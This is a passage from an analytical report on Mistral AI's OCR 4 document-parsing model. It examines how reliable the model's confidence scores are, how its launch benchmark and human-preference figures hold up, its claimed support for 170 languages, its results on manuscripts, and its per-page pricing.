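*Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) is the closest published match to the review example. Its model transcribed handwritten Old Nepali manuscripts, and the researchers flagged tokens for which the model's first choice was not much more probable than its second. This caught 236 of 941 wrong tokens, or 25%, far below the 70% assumed above. For 127 of those 236, the correct token was among the model's top three choices, so a review screen could have suggested it. OCR 4 may do better on office documents, which are much easier to read than old manuscripts.

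Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested token probabilities as confidence scores on business invoices. GPT-4o extracted fields such as dates and tax numbers and got about 26% of them wrong. The average log-probability of a value's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean, had an AUROC of 0.705 and an ECE of 0.245. Asking GPT-4o how confident it was did no better (AUROC 0.692), and measuring agreement across five extractions did only slightly better (AUROC 0.744).

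Kumar then trained a classifier on more detailed token statistics, including the lowest probability in each value, taken from two differently worded requests. It reached 0.880, so averaging seems to cause much of the weakness. A version that also used image quality, position on the page and the scores of a separate OCR engine reached 0.928. Kumar works for Perfios, a software vendor. The test set had only 267 fields, so small differences between these results mean little.

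In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, asked how many fields a bank could approve without review. They tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on two sets of invoices and one of advertising order forms. The models' stated confidence and their agreement across five runs had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. If at most 10% of approved fields could be wrong, the bank could use these signals to approve only 0.1% to 7.0% of fields.

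Their own method approved 49% to 72% under the same requirement. It checked whether the print was legible, whether the value was in its usual place on the page, and whether a second model read the same value. It also checked the arithmetic, which would catch the wrong tax in the earlier invoice, because $1,040.00 plus $89.86 does not equal $1,123.20. A 10% error rate is still far too high for payments. The method also needs past documents with known answers to learn from.

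Agreement over repeated runs did poorly because a model often makes the same mistake every time. A different model is less likely to repeat it. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method where several models read each image. The method accepts the text when the readings are similar and sends the other images to a stronger model. A second parser could also show an OCR 4 customer that a line is missing, which no word score can do, but the customer would have to pay for two readings of every page.

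How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy can vary widely with the task. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with an average confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. Its scores were too uniform for any cutoff to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yao and colleagues tested the same model on OCRBench v2, where token probabilities were more useful. About 73% of the answers above their cutoff were right, compared with 35% of those below it. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal states improved the decision to answer or abstain by a further 7.6% on average, but customers of a closed API don't have access to those states.

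Most of this research concerns answering questions or extracting fields, where a model can read every character correctly and still pick the wrong value. Confidence scores for plain transcription, as in OCR 4, may therefore be better at separating errors from correct text, but the studies give good reason not to assume so.

### Testing the scores before relying on them

Mistral AI has not published calibration figures for OCR 4 or OCR 4.1, an AUROC, or the share of errors that a given cutoff would catch. Apparently, no one else has published calibration figures for these models either. A customer who wants to rely on the confidence scores has to measure their reliability.

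This means proofreading whole pages, including the words with high scores, since checking only the flagged words can't reveal the errors the cutoff missed. With the error rate in the example, 25 pages would contain about 50 errors. If the cutoff caught 35 of them, or 70%, the true share it catches could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. With 100 pages and the same 70% result, the range narrows to 63% to 76%, though it would be wider in practice because errors tend to cluster on bad pages. The customer should also choose the cutoff on one set of pages and test it on another, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* advises.

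A company should retest its confidence cutoff when the model version changes. A cutoff tuned on `mistral-ocr-latest` in June 2026 needed retesting after July 16, when, according to Mistral AI's changelog, that name switched to OCR 4.1.

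## Mistral's accuracy claims at launch and how the benchmarks score

Mistral published accuracy figures for OCR 4, but none for how reliable its confidence scores are. It reported that human annotators preferred OCR 4 to rival systems on an average of 72% of documents, and that the model scored 85.20 on olmOCR-bench and 93.07 on OmniDocBench, two public benchmarks. Mistral produced all three numbers itself. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's new OCR model beats competitors in 72 percent of blind test*, the company also claims that OCR 4 beat every competitor it tested on both benchmarks.

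### The blind human comparison

Mistral collected more than 600 documents in at least 12 languages from outside vendors to represent the files companies work with. Independent annotators compared OCR 4's output with each competitor's, document by document, without knowing which system had produced which. They preferred OCR 4's output to each competitor's on most documents.

Automatic scoring can mark a correct table wrong because of its format, a problem human judges avoid. These documents are also less likely than the pages of a public benchmark to be in the systems' training data, though nobody outside Mistral can check this for OCR 4.

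The sample is large enough to show a clear preference. For one rival compared on 600 documents, a win rate of 72% has a sampling error of about 3.6 percentage points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times 0.28}{600}}\approx 0.036$$

The true rate would then plausibly lie between 68% and 76%, far above the 50% expected from a tie. Results for a single language would be much less certain. If the documents were spread evenly over 12 languages, each language would have about 50, and the margin of error would be 12 points. The formula also assumes that the documents are independent, but ten invoices from one supplier provide less information than ten from different suppliers.

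But the 72% is an average over all the rivals, and a customer is usually choosing between OCR 4 and one or two of them. Suppose there were six rivals, and OCR 4 beat them on 95%, 90%, 80%, 62%, 54% and 51% of documents (invented numbers). The average would be 72%, even though the 51% result can't be distinguished from a tie. Removing the two weakest rivals would lower the average to about 62%, although OCR 4 itself hadn't changed. Mistral gives only the average in its text and shows the win rate for each rival in a chart.

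Mistral also doesn't report how many annotators it used or how often they agreed. With only a few annotators, a shared preference for a certain layout could shift the result by more than the sampling error. It doesn't explain how it chose these documents from the vendors' material, either. A company that chooses documents after seeing how its model handles them can get almost any win rate it wants. There is no sign that Mistral did this, but publishing its selection rule would exclude the possibility.

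Even a perfect preference test doesn't measure the error rate, so a 72% win rate is compatible with many errors or almost none. For the invoice described earlier, one system might return a tidy table with the wrong total, $1,723.20, while another returns an untidy table with the correct total, $1,123.20. An annotator who doesn't compare every digit with the original may well prefer the first.

Mistral's post also quotes Aidan Donohue, an engineer at Rogo, who compared OCR 4 with leading "agentic" parsers, which use AI agents to work on the document. Donohue found OCR 4 equally accurate, at a much lower cost, on financial questions about documents full of charts and figures. This claim is more modest than Mistral's own and includes no accuracy scores.

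### olmOCR-bench: about five checks per page

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, built olmOCR-bench, which has 7,010 pass-or-fail tests on 1,403 pages. A test can require that certain text is present or absent, that one passage comes before another, that a table cell is in the right place relative to another, or that an equation has the right symbols in the right arrangement.

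A test for the invoice might look like this, in the format of the documentation that Mintlify hosts:

```json
{
  "pdf": "invoice.pdf",
  "id": "invoice_001",
  "type": "present",
  "text": "Total due, with 8% sales tax: $1,123.20",
  "threshold": 0.9
}
```

With a threshold of 0.9, a 90% match passes. A parser that reads the total as $1,723.20 still gets 38 of the line's 39 characters right, or 97%, so it passes. The tolerance keeps trivial differences from failing a good transcription, but here it would also allow a $600 error. Voxel51's description of the data set, *olmOCR-Bench*, lists a different setting, the maximum number of character edits that each test allows. If that number is zero, the text must be an exact match after the scorer normalizes it.

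The overall score is the average of seven categories and a baseline test that nearly every parser passes. The published figures for OCR 4.1, the July update, come from LightOn, which develops a competing model. Rangapur and colleagues reprint them beside the scores of Infinity-Parser2-Pro, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters:

| Category | OCR 4.1 | Infinity-Parser2-Pro |
|---|---|---|
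| Mathematics from arXiv papers | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics in old scans | 72.3 | 91.3 |
| Tables | 85.9 | 91.2 |
| Other old scans | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| Headers and footers | 91.4 | 95.8 |
| Multiple columns | 84.5 | 83.7 |
| Long passages of tiny text | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Baseline | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| **Average** | **81.9** | **87.6** |

OCR 4.1's score of 81.9 is the average of its eight category scores, so each category counts equally, however many tests it has. Mathematics from arXiv makes up roughly 2,900 of the 7,010 tests but only an eighth of the score. Mathematics in old scans, which an accounts department will rarely see, contributes 2.4 of the 5.7 points between these two systems.

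The score of 81.9 is also 3.3 points below the 85.20 that Mistral reported for OCR 4. The update may have made the model slightly worse on these pages, or LightOn and Mistral may have used different settings. Different settings are at least as likely an explanation, because scores on this benchmark often drop when someone other than the developer runs the model.

LlamaIndex's *OlmOCR-Bench Review* criticises the benchmark for having no tests of charts or handwriting and for excluding fillable forms and text in languages other than English. The benchmark's makers also kept only tables that Gemini Flash could parse consistently, which removed many with merged cells. The table tests mostly check whether one cell is next to another. In the invoice, such a test could confirm that "$980.00" is under "Amount" even if the parser had dropped the delivery row. LlamaIndex has an interest in this criticism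 because it sells a parser designed for complex tables and charts, but the exclusions are real. A high score on olmOCR-bench is good evidence of how well a parser reads English research papers, but weak evidence of how well it reads insurance forms.

Training a model on tests of this kind may also raise its score above its general accuracy, a concern that applies more to Mistral's open-weight rivals. *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) describes using such tests both to evaluate the project's own model and as a reward when training it on synthetic documents. LightOn trained an earlier model with the same sort of reward. It is not known whether Mistral trained OCR 4 this way.

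### OmniDocBench: three measures in one number

OmniDocBench compares the whole page with a reference transcription and gives partial credit.

For text, the measure is normalized edit distance. This is the number of characters that need to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the longer text. Misreading "$1,123.20" as "$1,723.20" gives a distance of 0.11, because one of the nine characters is wrong. In a passage of 2,000 characters, that mistake adds only 0.0005, the same as a wrong letter in "the".

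For tables, the measure is TEDS (tree-edit-distance-based similarity). The scorer represents a table as a tree, in which the table branches into rows and the rows into cells, and works out how many changes would turn the output's tree into the reference's:

$$\text{TEDS}=1-\frac{\text{cost of the changes}}{\text{number of nodes in the larger tree}}$$

The invoice's table has three rows of four cells, so its tree has 16 nodes (one for the table, three for the rows and twelve for the cells). If a parser drops the delivery row, five nodes are missing and TEDS falls to 1 − 5/16, or 0.69. If it instead misreads one digit of "$980.00", the error counts as only a seventh of a node and TEDS stays at 0.99. TEDS is therefore useful for detecting the lost rows and shifted columns that vision-language models tend to produce, but a wrong amount barely changes the score.

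Formulas need a different measure because LaTeX, the notation for mathematics, often has several ways to write the same thing. CDM (character detection matching) turns the output and the reference formula into images and matches their symbols by identity and position, so notations that look the same get the same score. In "x² + y² = 1", which has seven symbols, one misread symbol leaves six matches. The F1 score, which penalizes both the wrong symbol in the output and the missing one from the reference, is then 12/14, or 0.86.

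CodeSOTA gives the formula for the overall score, with TEDS and CDM on a scale of 0 to 100:

$$\text{Overall}=\frac{(1-\text{edit distance})\times 100+\text{TEDS}+\text{CDM}}{3}$$

*Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), which presents a small model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, includes results for an earlier Mistral model, listed only as "Mistral OCR". The Mistral model's edit distance of 0.097 gives it a text score of 90.3. Its CDM is 89.91, and it did clearly worse on tables, with a TEDS of 76.78. The overall score is the average of these three scores, 85.66. The benchmark also measures reading order, but that doesn't count toward the overall score.

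Mistral doesn't say which version of OmniDocBench produced its score of 93.07. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that scores are comparable only within one version. The benchmark has grown from 981 pages to 1,355 and then, in version 1.6, to 1,651. According to *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), version 1.6 added a group of structurally complex pages and changed how the scorer matches formulas to the reference.

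Whether OCR 4 beat PaddleOCR-VL, the open-weight parser that CodeSOTA compared with OCR 3, depends on which version of the benchmark Mistral used. PaddleOCR-VL, which was already available in 2025, scores 92.86 on the older 1,355-page set and 94.18 on version 1.6. OCR 4 was slightly ahead if Mistral used the older set, but more than a point behind if it used version 1.6.

High scores on OmniDocBench may not carry over to worse images. Wild-OmniDocBench tests models on pages rephotographed with glare, blur and distorted perspective. Xiaomi's model scores 96.83 on OmniDocBench 1.6 but 87.94 on Wild-OmniDocBench, and Tencent's HunyuanOCR-1.5 falls from 94.74 to 77.62. Mistral published no result for OCR 4 on such photographs, although the service accepts them.

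### Mistral's audit of its own mismatches

Mistral examined cases where OCR 4's output did not match the benchmarks' answers. It sorted the scoring problems it found into five categories and concluded that the scores are "directional", meaning a rough guide to quality.

Other developers have found many such problems. Rangapur and colleagues examined the 440 arXiv mathematics tests that their model, OCRia-1, had failed. In 143 of them, the model's formula looked the same on the page as the reference, but its LaTeX was written differently. Counting those as correct would raise the model's score in that category from 85.0% to 89.9%, but its overall score by only about 0.6 points, because the category is an eighth of the total.

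Headers and footers can lower a score much more. Parsers are supposed to leave them out, so one that copies every running header fails those tests. LightOn's second model, LightOnOCR-2-1B, scored 19.7 in this category. LightOn reported an overall score of 83.2, plus or minus 0.9, without this category, but the score across all eight categories is 75.2. OCR 4 can return headers and footers separately from the main text, so its result may depend heavily on whether the tester uses that option. A drop in this category from 91.4 to 19.7 would lower the overall score by about nine points.

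OmniDocBench has had trouble handling differences in how parsers divide a page. One parser may return two paragraphs as a single block, while another returns the same words as two blocks. According to the Xiaomi report, the matching in version 1.6 is more tolerant of these differences, which suggests that older scores penalized some parsers for harmless choices.

Image resolution also affects results. When Rangapur and colleagues gave OCRia-1 about twice as much image data per page, without changing the model, its olmOCR-bench score rose 2.4 points. They concluded that a gap of two or three points between systems can come from resolution alone.

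Mistral deserves credit for investigating these problems and warning readers about them. But an audit of mismatches can find only correct answers that were marked wrong, not wrong answers that were marked correct, such as the misread total in the earlier example. The same flaws also lower rivals' scores, so fixing them would raise every model's score and might not improve OCR 4's rank. And if the scores are only directional, they are weak evidence for a claim to first place, yet Mistral lists the "top overall score" on olmOCR-bench among the highlights of its launch post.

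### First among which systems?

Mistral compared OCR 4 with specialized OCR models, general-purpose models, document services for companies and its own OCR 3. It ran the competing systems itself instead of using their published scores. This allows a tester to treat every system the same way, but developers usually know the best settings only for their own model.

Rangapur and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested six rivals at the benchmark's standard resolution. All six scored lower than in their published results, by 1.8 to 5.7 points. Four of them had published scores close to OCR 4's or above it:

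| Model | Published olmOCR-bench score | Score in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 87.6 | 83.2 |
| LightOnOCR-3-4B | 86.3 | 82.1 |
| Chandra 2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| dots.mocr | 83.9 | 80.1 |

OCR 4's score of 85.20 is lower than three of the published scores but higher than all four rerun scores. A company can therefore test its rivals' models in good faith and find that its own scores highest, even though those rivals report better results. The tester's own model also came first in this rerun, with 83.5.

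Comparing published scores is fairer, since each developer then presents its model at its best. On that basis, OCR 4 was near the top but not first. Nanonets, which sells document-reading software, listed its own OCR-3 at 87.4 in its ranking, IDP Leaderboard's *OlmOCR Bench*, in spring 2026, before Mistral's launch. Infinity-Parser2 was also in use by launch day, though the technical report giving its score of 87.6 came out in July. LightOnOCR-3 was not released until October.

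Datalab's Chandra 2, whose weights anyone can download, scores 0.6 points higher than OCR 4. Datalab corrected Chandra 2's score from 85.9 to 85.8 on its *chandra-ocr-2* page. If the margin of error is similar to the one LightOn reports, the lead is too small to show which model is better.

On OmniDocBench, OCR 4 looks weaker against the open-weight models. These are some of the version 1.6 scores in the Xiaomi report:

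| Model | Text edit distance | Formulas (CDM) | Tables (TEDS) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 0.031 | 98.50 | 95.11 | 96.83 |
| OvisOCR2 | 0.025 | 97.53 | 94.76 | 96.58 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 0.036 | 97.45 | 93.42 | 95.75 |
| GLM-OCR | 0.044 | 97.18 | 92.83 | 95.22 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 0.040 | 95.91 | 90.65 | 94.18 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 0.042 | 95.79 | 90.16 | 93.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.064 | 95.99 | 89.15 | 92.91 |
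| GPT-5.2 | 0.114 | 88.21 | 82.95 | 86.59 |

Fifteen specialized OCR models in the full list score above 93.07, and most of them have around four billion parameters or fewer. Some came out after OCR 4, but GLM-OCR's technical report dates from March 2026, and readers were asking about Baidu's Unlimited-OCR on the day of Mistral's launch. The top scores have barely risen since then. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), which Alibaba published in October, reports 96.74 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 0.16 more than its predecessor.

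OCR 4 does better against general-purpose models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both score below its 93.07 on version 1.6, although Gemini is only 0.16 points behind. On Nanonets' olmOCR-bench ranking, GPT-5.4 scored 73.4, Claude Opus 4.6 69.3 and Gemini 3 Pro 67.7, all far below OCR 4's 85.20.

Which model looks more accurate can depend on the benchmark. GLM-OCR scores two points above OCR 4's figure on OmniDocBench, but Nanonets measured it at 68.4 on olmOCR-bench, almost 17 points below OCR 4.

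Some of the open-weight lead may also come from targeting the benchmarks. Infinity-Parser2's developers repeatedly tested their model on a fixed set of benchmarks and collected new training pages of the kinds it had failed on. They didn't train on the benchmark pages themselves, and they stopped when further rounds brought negligible gains. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it should raise benchmark scores more than accuracy on a customer's own files. That strengthens Mistral's case for a separate human comparison and is a reason not to read too much into a three-point deficit.

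OCR 4 may well have scored highest among the systems Mistral tested, but that doesn't show it was the most accurate parser available to companies in June 2026. On published scores, it wasn't first on either benchmark, unless its OmniDocBench figure comes from an older version where the leaders scored lower.

### How readers reacted

Many readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were sceptical of Mistral's announcement when it was posted there on launch day. One of them, themanmaran, was reluctant to test OCR 4, saying that earlier versions had been "98% accurate based on internal benchmarks of 4 pdfs" and then did worse than almost everything else on the market. The "4 pdfs" is a joke, but the complaint has some basis. In a 2025 test by OmniAI, which the comment linked to, Mistral's first model trailed two general-purpose Qwen models. OmniAI sells a competing product,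 and the comment's wording suggests that themanmaran had a part in such tests.

The same commenter objected that Mistral used the "known limitations" of public benchmarks as a reason to lead with an internal one. Mistral wrote in the launch post that it added independent human judges, who didn't know which system they were judging, because automatic scores contain errors. That reasonably answers the charge that automatic scores alone are misleading, but it doesn't address the objection about internal tests, since Mistral still chose the documents and the rival systems.

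The two public scores are still an improvement on Mistral's first OCR launch, which relied on an unpublished test set. Anyone with an account can now run the model on the same pages and check the results. But they can't easily measure progress since OCR 3 because, as another commenter pointed out, Mistral used different benchmarks when it launched that model.

Several readers complained that the vertical axes of the bar charts started at 50 or 95 instead of zero. On an axis that starts at 95, the bar for a score of 99 is twice as tall as the bar for 97. A shortened axis can be useful when scores are close to 100, because 97% accuracy means three times as many errors as 99%, but the two bars would look nearly identical on a full axis. A chart of error rates would also show that threefold difference, without exaggerating the difference in accuracy.

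A few people had already tried the model. One ran it on scanned magazines and was generally impressed with how it ordered the irregular layouts and cropped the pictures. Another found that it had replaced all the American double quotation marks with single ones, and called the model useless for the US. Both reports are anecdotes, but olmOCR-bench could easily miss the quotation mark error because it has about five tests per page, so most of the punctuation on a page never affects the score.

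## The claim of 170 languages

Mistral AI says that OCR 4 supports 170 languages in 10 language groups, but its published evidence covers less than that. The launch post compares systems across eight groups on Crawl Multilingual, an internal test where OCR 4 scored 0.98 overall. Mistral doesn't state how many languages the test includes, so the score can't be taken as accuracy across all 170. The blind human comparison used documents in at least 12 languages.

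Five of the eight groups cover regions: Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Middle East, East Asia and Southeast Asia. The others are English, Chinese and "specialized" languages. Mistral AI claims first place in all eight. It shows the results by group in charts, but the text gives only the overall score, which could hide a weak group. If seven groups scored 0.99 and the eighth 0.91, the average would still be 0.98. Each group score is also an average over several languages, so a single language could score much lower than its group.

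Mistral also doesn't define the score. If 0.98 means 98% of characters are correct, a page of 2,000 characters has about 40 errors. For its first OCR model, the company published separate figures for eleven languages, so a customer could look up Turkish or Hindi. One reader in the launch-day Hacker News thread asked for a complete list of OCR 4's languages with a benchmark for each.

### Which languages are "specialized"?

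Mistral reports its widest lead in the specialized group, which consists of Hindi, Japanese, Georgian, Bengali, Armenian, Hebrew, Greek, Gujarati, Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Telugu. It says many competing systems degrade sharply on specialized and low-resource languages, which have little text for training a model. But some languages in the group are widely spoken. Hindi has roughly 600 million speakers, Bengali well over 200 million and Japanese about 120 million. A Hacker News reader found it odd that Mistral had put Hindi and Japanese under "Rare Languages". Another took the label to mean languages under-represented in the training data.

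That second reading fits only part of the group. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 158 scripts into three tiers by how common they are on the web. The scripts of Hindi, Japanese, Greek and Hebrew are in the middle tier, and those of the other eight languages are in the bottom one. A wide lead on the group's average could come from either part, or mostly from rivals failing completely on two or three of the scripts.

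The result is some evidence that OCR 4 reads Georgian or Kannada better than its rivals do, but it doesn't extend to Amharic, Sinhala or Tibetan, which aren't on the list.

A count of languages also makes coverage look more varied than it is, because many languages share an alphabet. Of the 149 languages in the benchmark *MORE* (2026), 80 use the Latin alphabet and 26 use Cyrillic. If Mistral's 170 have a similar mix, about 120 use one of these two alphabets. A model that reads French and Polish well needs to learn only a few more accented letters to read many other languages in the Latin alphabet. Khmer requires much more learning because it has its own script.

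### Why some scripts are harder

Arabic letters join up, and most change shape depending on their place in the word. Several differ only in the number or position of small dots, which a poor scan can easily lose. Both the text and the columns run from right to left. In *MDPBench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that two open-weight parsers, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and dots.ocr, often read two-column Arabic pages from left to right, which can produce sentences that make no sense even when every word is correct.

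In Hindi and many other Indian languages, vowel signs attach above, below or beside a consonant, and consonants can merge into a single compound shape. Li and colleagues found that models tend to keep the base letters and drop the signs, which turned the name Arvind into "Aravid". Thai has no spaces between words, and models insert some, much like "bigge st" for "biggest".

Russian has a less visible problem. Several Cyrillic capitals look identical to Latin ones, and models sometimes output the Latin letter. A reader would not notice, but a search for the correctly typed word would fail because computers treat the two letters as different characters.

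The amount of training text seems to matter even more than the shapes. Kargaran and colleagues rendered real sentences as images and counted how many each model transcribed with at most 5% of the characters wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of 14 systems, met that standard on 95.3% of sentences in the Latin alphabet, 82.7% in the nine middle-tier scripts and 7.7% in the other 148. Those 148 include ancient scripts such as Linear B, so the 7.7% doesn't show how well the model reads Bengali or Georgian. Still, most of the models did well on fewer than ten scripts. The test included no Mistral model.

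The same study found that a model shown an unfamiliar script often writes fluent text in a similar script that it can read. It may turn Gujarati into Devanagari (the script of Hindi), or Thaana (the script of the Maldives) into Arabic. This may explain a Hacker News user's results with OCR 4 on Malayalam. The model read ordinary handwriting accurately but mistook a slightly different style for Kannada, a related script. The user said that a model from the Indian company Sarvam read the sample with one error. These are one user's results, so they don't establish an error rate for Malayalam.

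Competing models also vary widely in how well they read Malayalam. In Sarvam's own test, the model it sells got 91.6% of words right, compared with 87.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 56.7% for GPT-5.2 and 20.0% for Google's smaller Gemma 3. Sarvam's table has no result for Mistral.

Output in the wrong script is easy to catch because each script has its own range of character codes. A few lines of code can flag a Malayalam document that comes back in Kannada letters, but spotting a missing vowel sign in Hindi takes someone who reads Hindi.

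### How far scores fall from one language to another

MDPBench tests whole pages in 17 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Li and colleagues, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the software company Kingsoft Office, collected 850 digital pages. They printed each page or displayed it on a screen, and photographed it three times, twice indoors and once outdoors. Some photographs have creased paper, glare, shadows or odd camera angles. Scores were on average 17.8% lower for photographs than for digital pages, and 14.0% lower for languages in other scripts than for those in the Latin alphabet.

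The differences between models are much larger than those averages suggest. In this table, the language scores combine digital and photographed pages:

| Model | Digital | Photographed | English | Hindi | Arabic | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 80.6 |
| dots.mocr | 90.5 | 77.2 | 87.4 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 77.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 87.4 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 71.3 | 68.4 |
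| GPT-5.2 | 85.6 | 63.0 | 79.4 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| GLM-OCR | 77.9 | 63.7 | 84.5 | 39.6 | 21.7 | 27.4 |

GLM-OCR scored two points above OCR 4's figure on OmniDocBench, which has only English and Chinese pages. GLM-OCR reads English well here, but its Arabic output would be of little use. A high score on OmniDocBench is therefore not evidence that OCR 4, or any other model, can read 170 languages.

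Gemini's lowest score, 74.8, was for Japanese, so Mistral has some reason to group Japanese with difficult languages. But the pages differ between languages, and the Japanese ones may have had harder layouts.

Finding the blocks on a page depends much less on the language than reading the text does. MinerU2.5, another open-weight parser, scored below 10 overall on Arabic, Hindi and Russian, but above 85% on locating the blocks in all three. If OCR 4 behaves similarly, a well-placed box around a paragraph doesn't mean the text inside it is right.

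MORE covers far more languages with fewer pages for each. It uses one random page from each of up to ten web PDFs per language. Its makers all work for Tencent, whose HunyuanOCR came first with 92.42 out of 100. On text, HunyuanOCR scored 97.5 for languages in the Latin alphabet, 90.0 for Cyrillic and 80.2 for Arabic script. It scored only 63.1 for a group of 20 languages with Indian and related scripts, though no other model in the comparison scored higher on that group.

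Those scores are for blocks that people had already marked and cut out. When the models had to find the blocks themselves, HunyuanOCR fell from first place to fifth with a score of 76.08, and dots.ocr came first with 80.68. The second set of scores is more relevant to a customer who sends whole pages to a parser.

MORE measures language confusion by running a language detector on each model's output. dots.ocr scored 94.45 on text, but the detector recognized the right language in only 84.4% of its passages. Some of that gap is probably due to detector errors, since the detector can confuse closely related languages even when the transcription is perfect. But models do sometimes switch languages outright, and Li and colleagues show a Vietnamese page that dots.mocr transcribed as Chinese.

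Models did worst on tables in MORE. Despite its excellent text score, dots.ocr scored only 39.81 on them. On Punjabi tables, the best of seven models reached 41.68, though MORE has just 94 tables across all languages, so that figure can't be based on many. Models were also weak on tables in MDPBench, where Gemini scored 75.9 on digital tables and 69.2 on photographed ones.

Both benchmarks are flawed because models that the researchers later tested wrote the first drafts of the answers, which people then corrected. If a corrector missed a mistake, the model that made it would get credit for repeating it, and a system that drafted none of the answers, such as OCR 4, would lose a point for reading the page correctly.

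Neither study tested a Mistral model. Newer models have improved on MDPBench. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* gives Alibaba's 0.8-billion-parameter model the highest overall score in its comparison, and *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026) describes an Ant Group model trained specifically on 21 groups of languages and scripts. OCR 4 has had one outside multilingual test, on tables in nine languages. Sid and Ritvik (2026) ran it for Pulse, a competitor of Mistral, and reported the results in *Evaluating Mistral OCR 4 on PulseBench-Tab*.

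### Manuscripts and old print

The French technology site Numerama made a bigger claim for OCR 4. Cadot (2026), in *Mistral lance OCR 4, une IA capable de déchiffrer les manuscrits*, presents it as an AI that can decipher manuscripts, and a teaser for the article raises the possibility that it could finally empty the archive boxes. The French word *manuscrits* covers both old parchments and recent handwritten forms, and reading one is a very different task from reading the other.

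Mistral's launch post mentions early users who digitize company archives, but its text has no score for handwriting or historical documents. Mistral did publish scores for both for OCR 3, including 96.7% for historical scans, according to PyImageSearch. The nearest outside figure for the newer model comes from olmOCR-bench, where OCR 4.1 scored 47.9 on old scans, its lowest category. Those scans are in English.

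There appears to be no published study of OCR 4 or 4.1 on historical handwriting. The best available evidence, which concerns an older model, is *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026). It tested 16 systems, including "Mistral OCR", on 453 images in 29 languages. Most of the images were historical, and 63% were handwritten. The paper cites Mistral's March 2025 announcement but doesn't specify which version it tested. The three researchers work for Teklia, a Paris company that develops text recognition for archives.

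They measured the character error rate, which works like OmniDocBench's edit distance but always divides by the length of the correct text. The rate can therefore exceed 100% if a model writes a lot of text that isn't on the page.

| System | Printed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.6% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.5% | 31.2% |
| Mistral OCR | 56.1% | 43.6% |
| Azure Layout | 30.8% | 49.1% |

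Boillet and colleagues write that Mistral's models did significantly worse than the leaders, especially on handwriting. That is fair for the company's general-purpose models, but Mistral OCR had the third-lowest error rate on handwriting, although at 43.6% it is still far too high for a usable transcription. Mistral OCR was also about 17 times as fast as Gemini. Its worse result on print is surprising, and may come partly from reading columns in the wrong order, which counts as many wrong characters even if the model reads each word correctly.

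The age and condition of a document affected the results at least as much as its language. On modern Arabic news pages, Mistral OCR made errors in 2.3% of characters, the lowest rate of any system. Across all the Arabic collections, which include manuscripts from the 9th to the 19th century, the rate was 19.4%. For English, the rate was 4.0% on modern handwriting, level with Gemini, but 57.9% overall. It was 84.2% for Greek and 73.5% for Hebrew. Most of these figures come from about ten pages per collection, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 58% within one language is too wide to be chance.

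Research on particular manuscript traditions gives more reasons to be cautious about a general claim. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could improve an OCR engine's first reading. It helped on aged print and on some manuscripts in Naskh, a common style of Arabic writing, but made the results worse on manuscripts in Maghribi, a North African style. For Indian manuscripts, *UniLipi* (2026) describes an extreme shortage of transcribed training examples, and most existing tools handle only one script each. Even on scans of printed Ancient Greek and Arabic books, Karamolegkou and colleagues saw vision-language models repeat themselves endlessly or switch to another script, errors that the traditional OCR systems did not make.

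Users' experiences with the current models are mixed. In spelk's *Mistral OCR 4.1*, a Hacker News thread from August 2026, one person tried the update on a scholarly book with Fraktur (an old German typeface), ligatures and editors' symbols, and found it nothing special. Another said that a Mistral model had read a batch of handwritten email addresses correctly on the first pass, after ChatGPT had needed many corrections. A third had Claude compare OCR 4.0's text with the page images, and Claude found whole sentences that OCR 4.0 had made up in the middle of a page.

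## What OCR 4 costs per page, against its rivals

Mistral AI launched OCR 4 at $4 per 1,000 pages, or $2 through its batch interface. The price is $5 with Document AI, which fills in fields the customer defines. Mistral lists the $5 as the price for annotated pages, so it presumably includes the $4 charge for reading them. Customers who take only the text, without the bounding boxes, pay the same as those who take both.

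### What "from $2" means

The Next Web's *Mistral OCR 4 targets the enterprise back office* (2026) correctly reports that the price "starts at $2 per 1,000 pages", but that rate is only for customers who can wait for their results.

With an ordinary request, a program sends a document and gets the reply as soon as OCR 4 finishes. In batch mode, it uploads a file of up to a million requests, each with its own ID, and Mistral queues the job. The program then has to check the job's status until it can download the results. Mistral's *Batch Inference* recommends batch mode for large volumes of work that isn't urgent.

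According to Mistral's *Batch API*, a batch job has 24 hours to finish by default, and the customer can set any limit from one hour to a week. A job that reaches its limit can end unfinished. Individual requests can also fail, so the customer's program has to find the missing documents by their IDs and resend them. Neither guide gives a guaranteed completion time.

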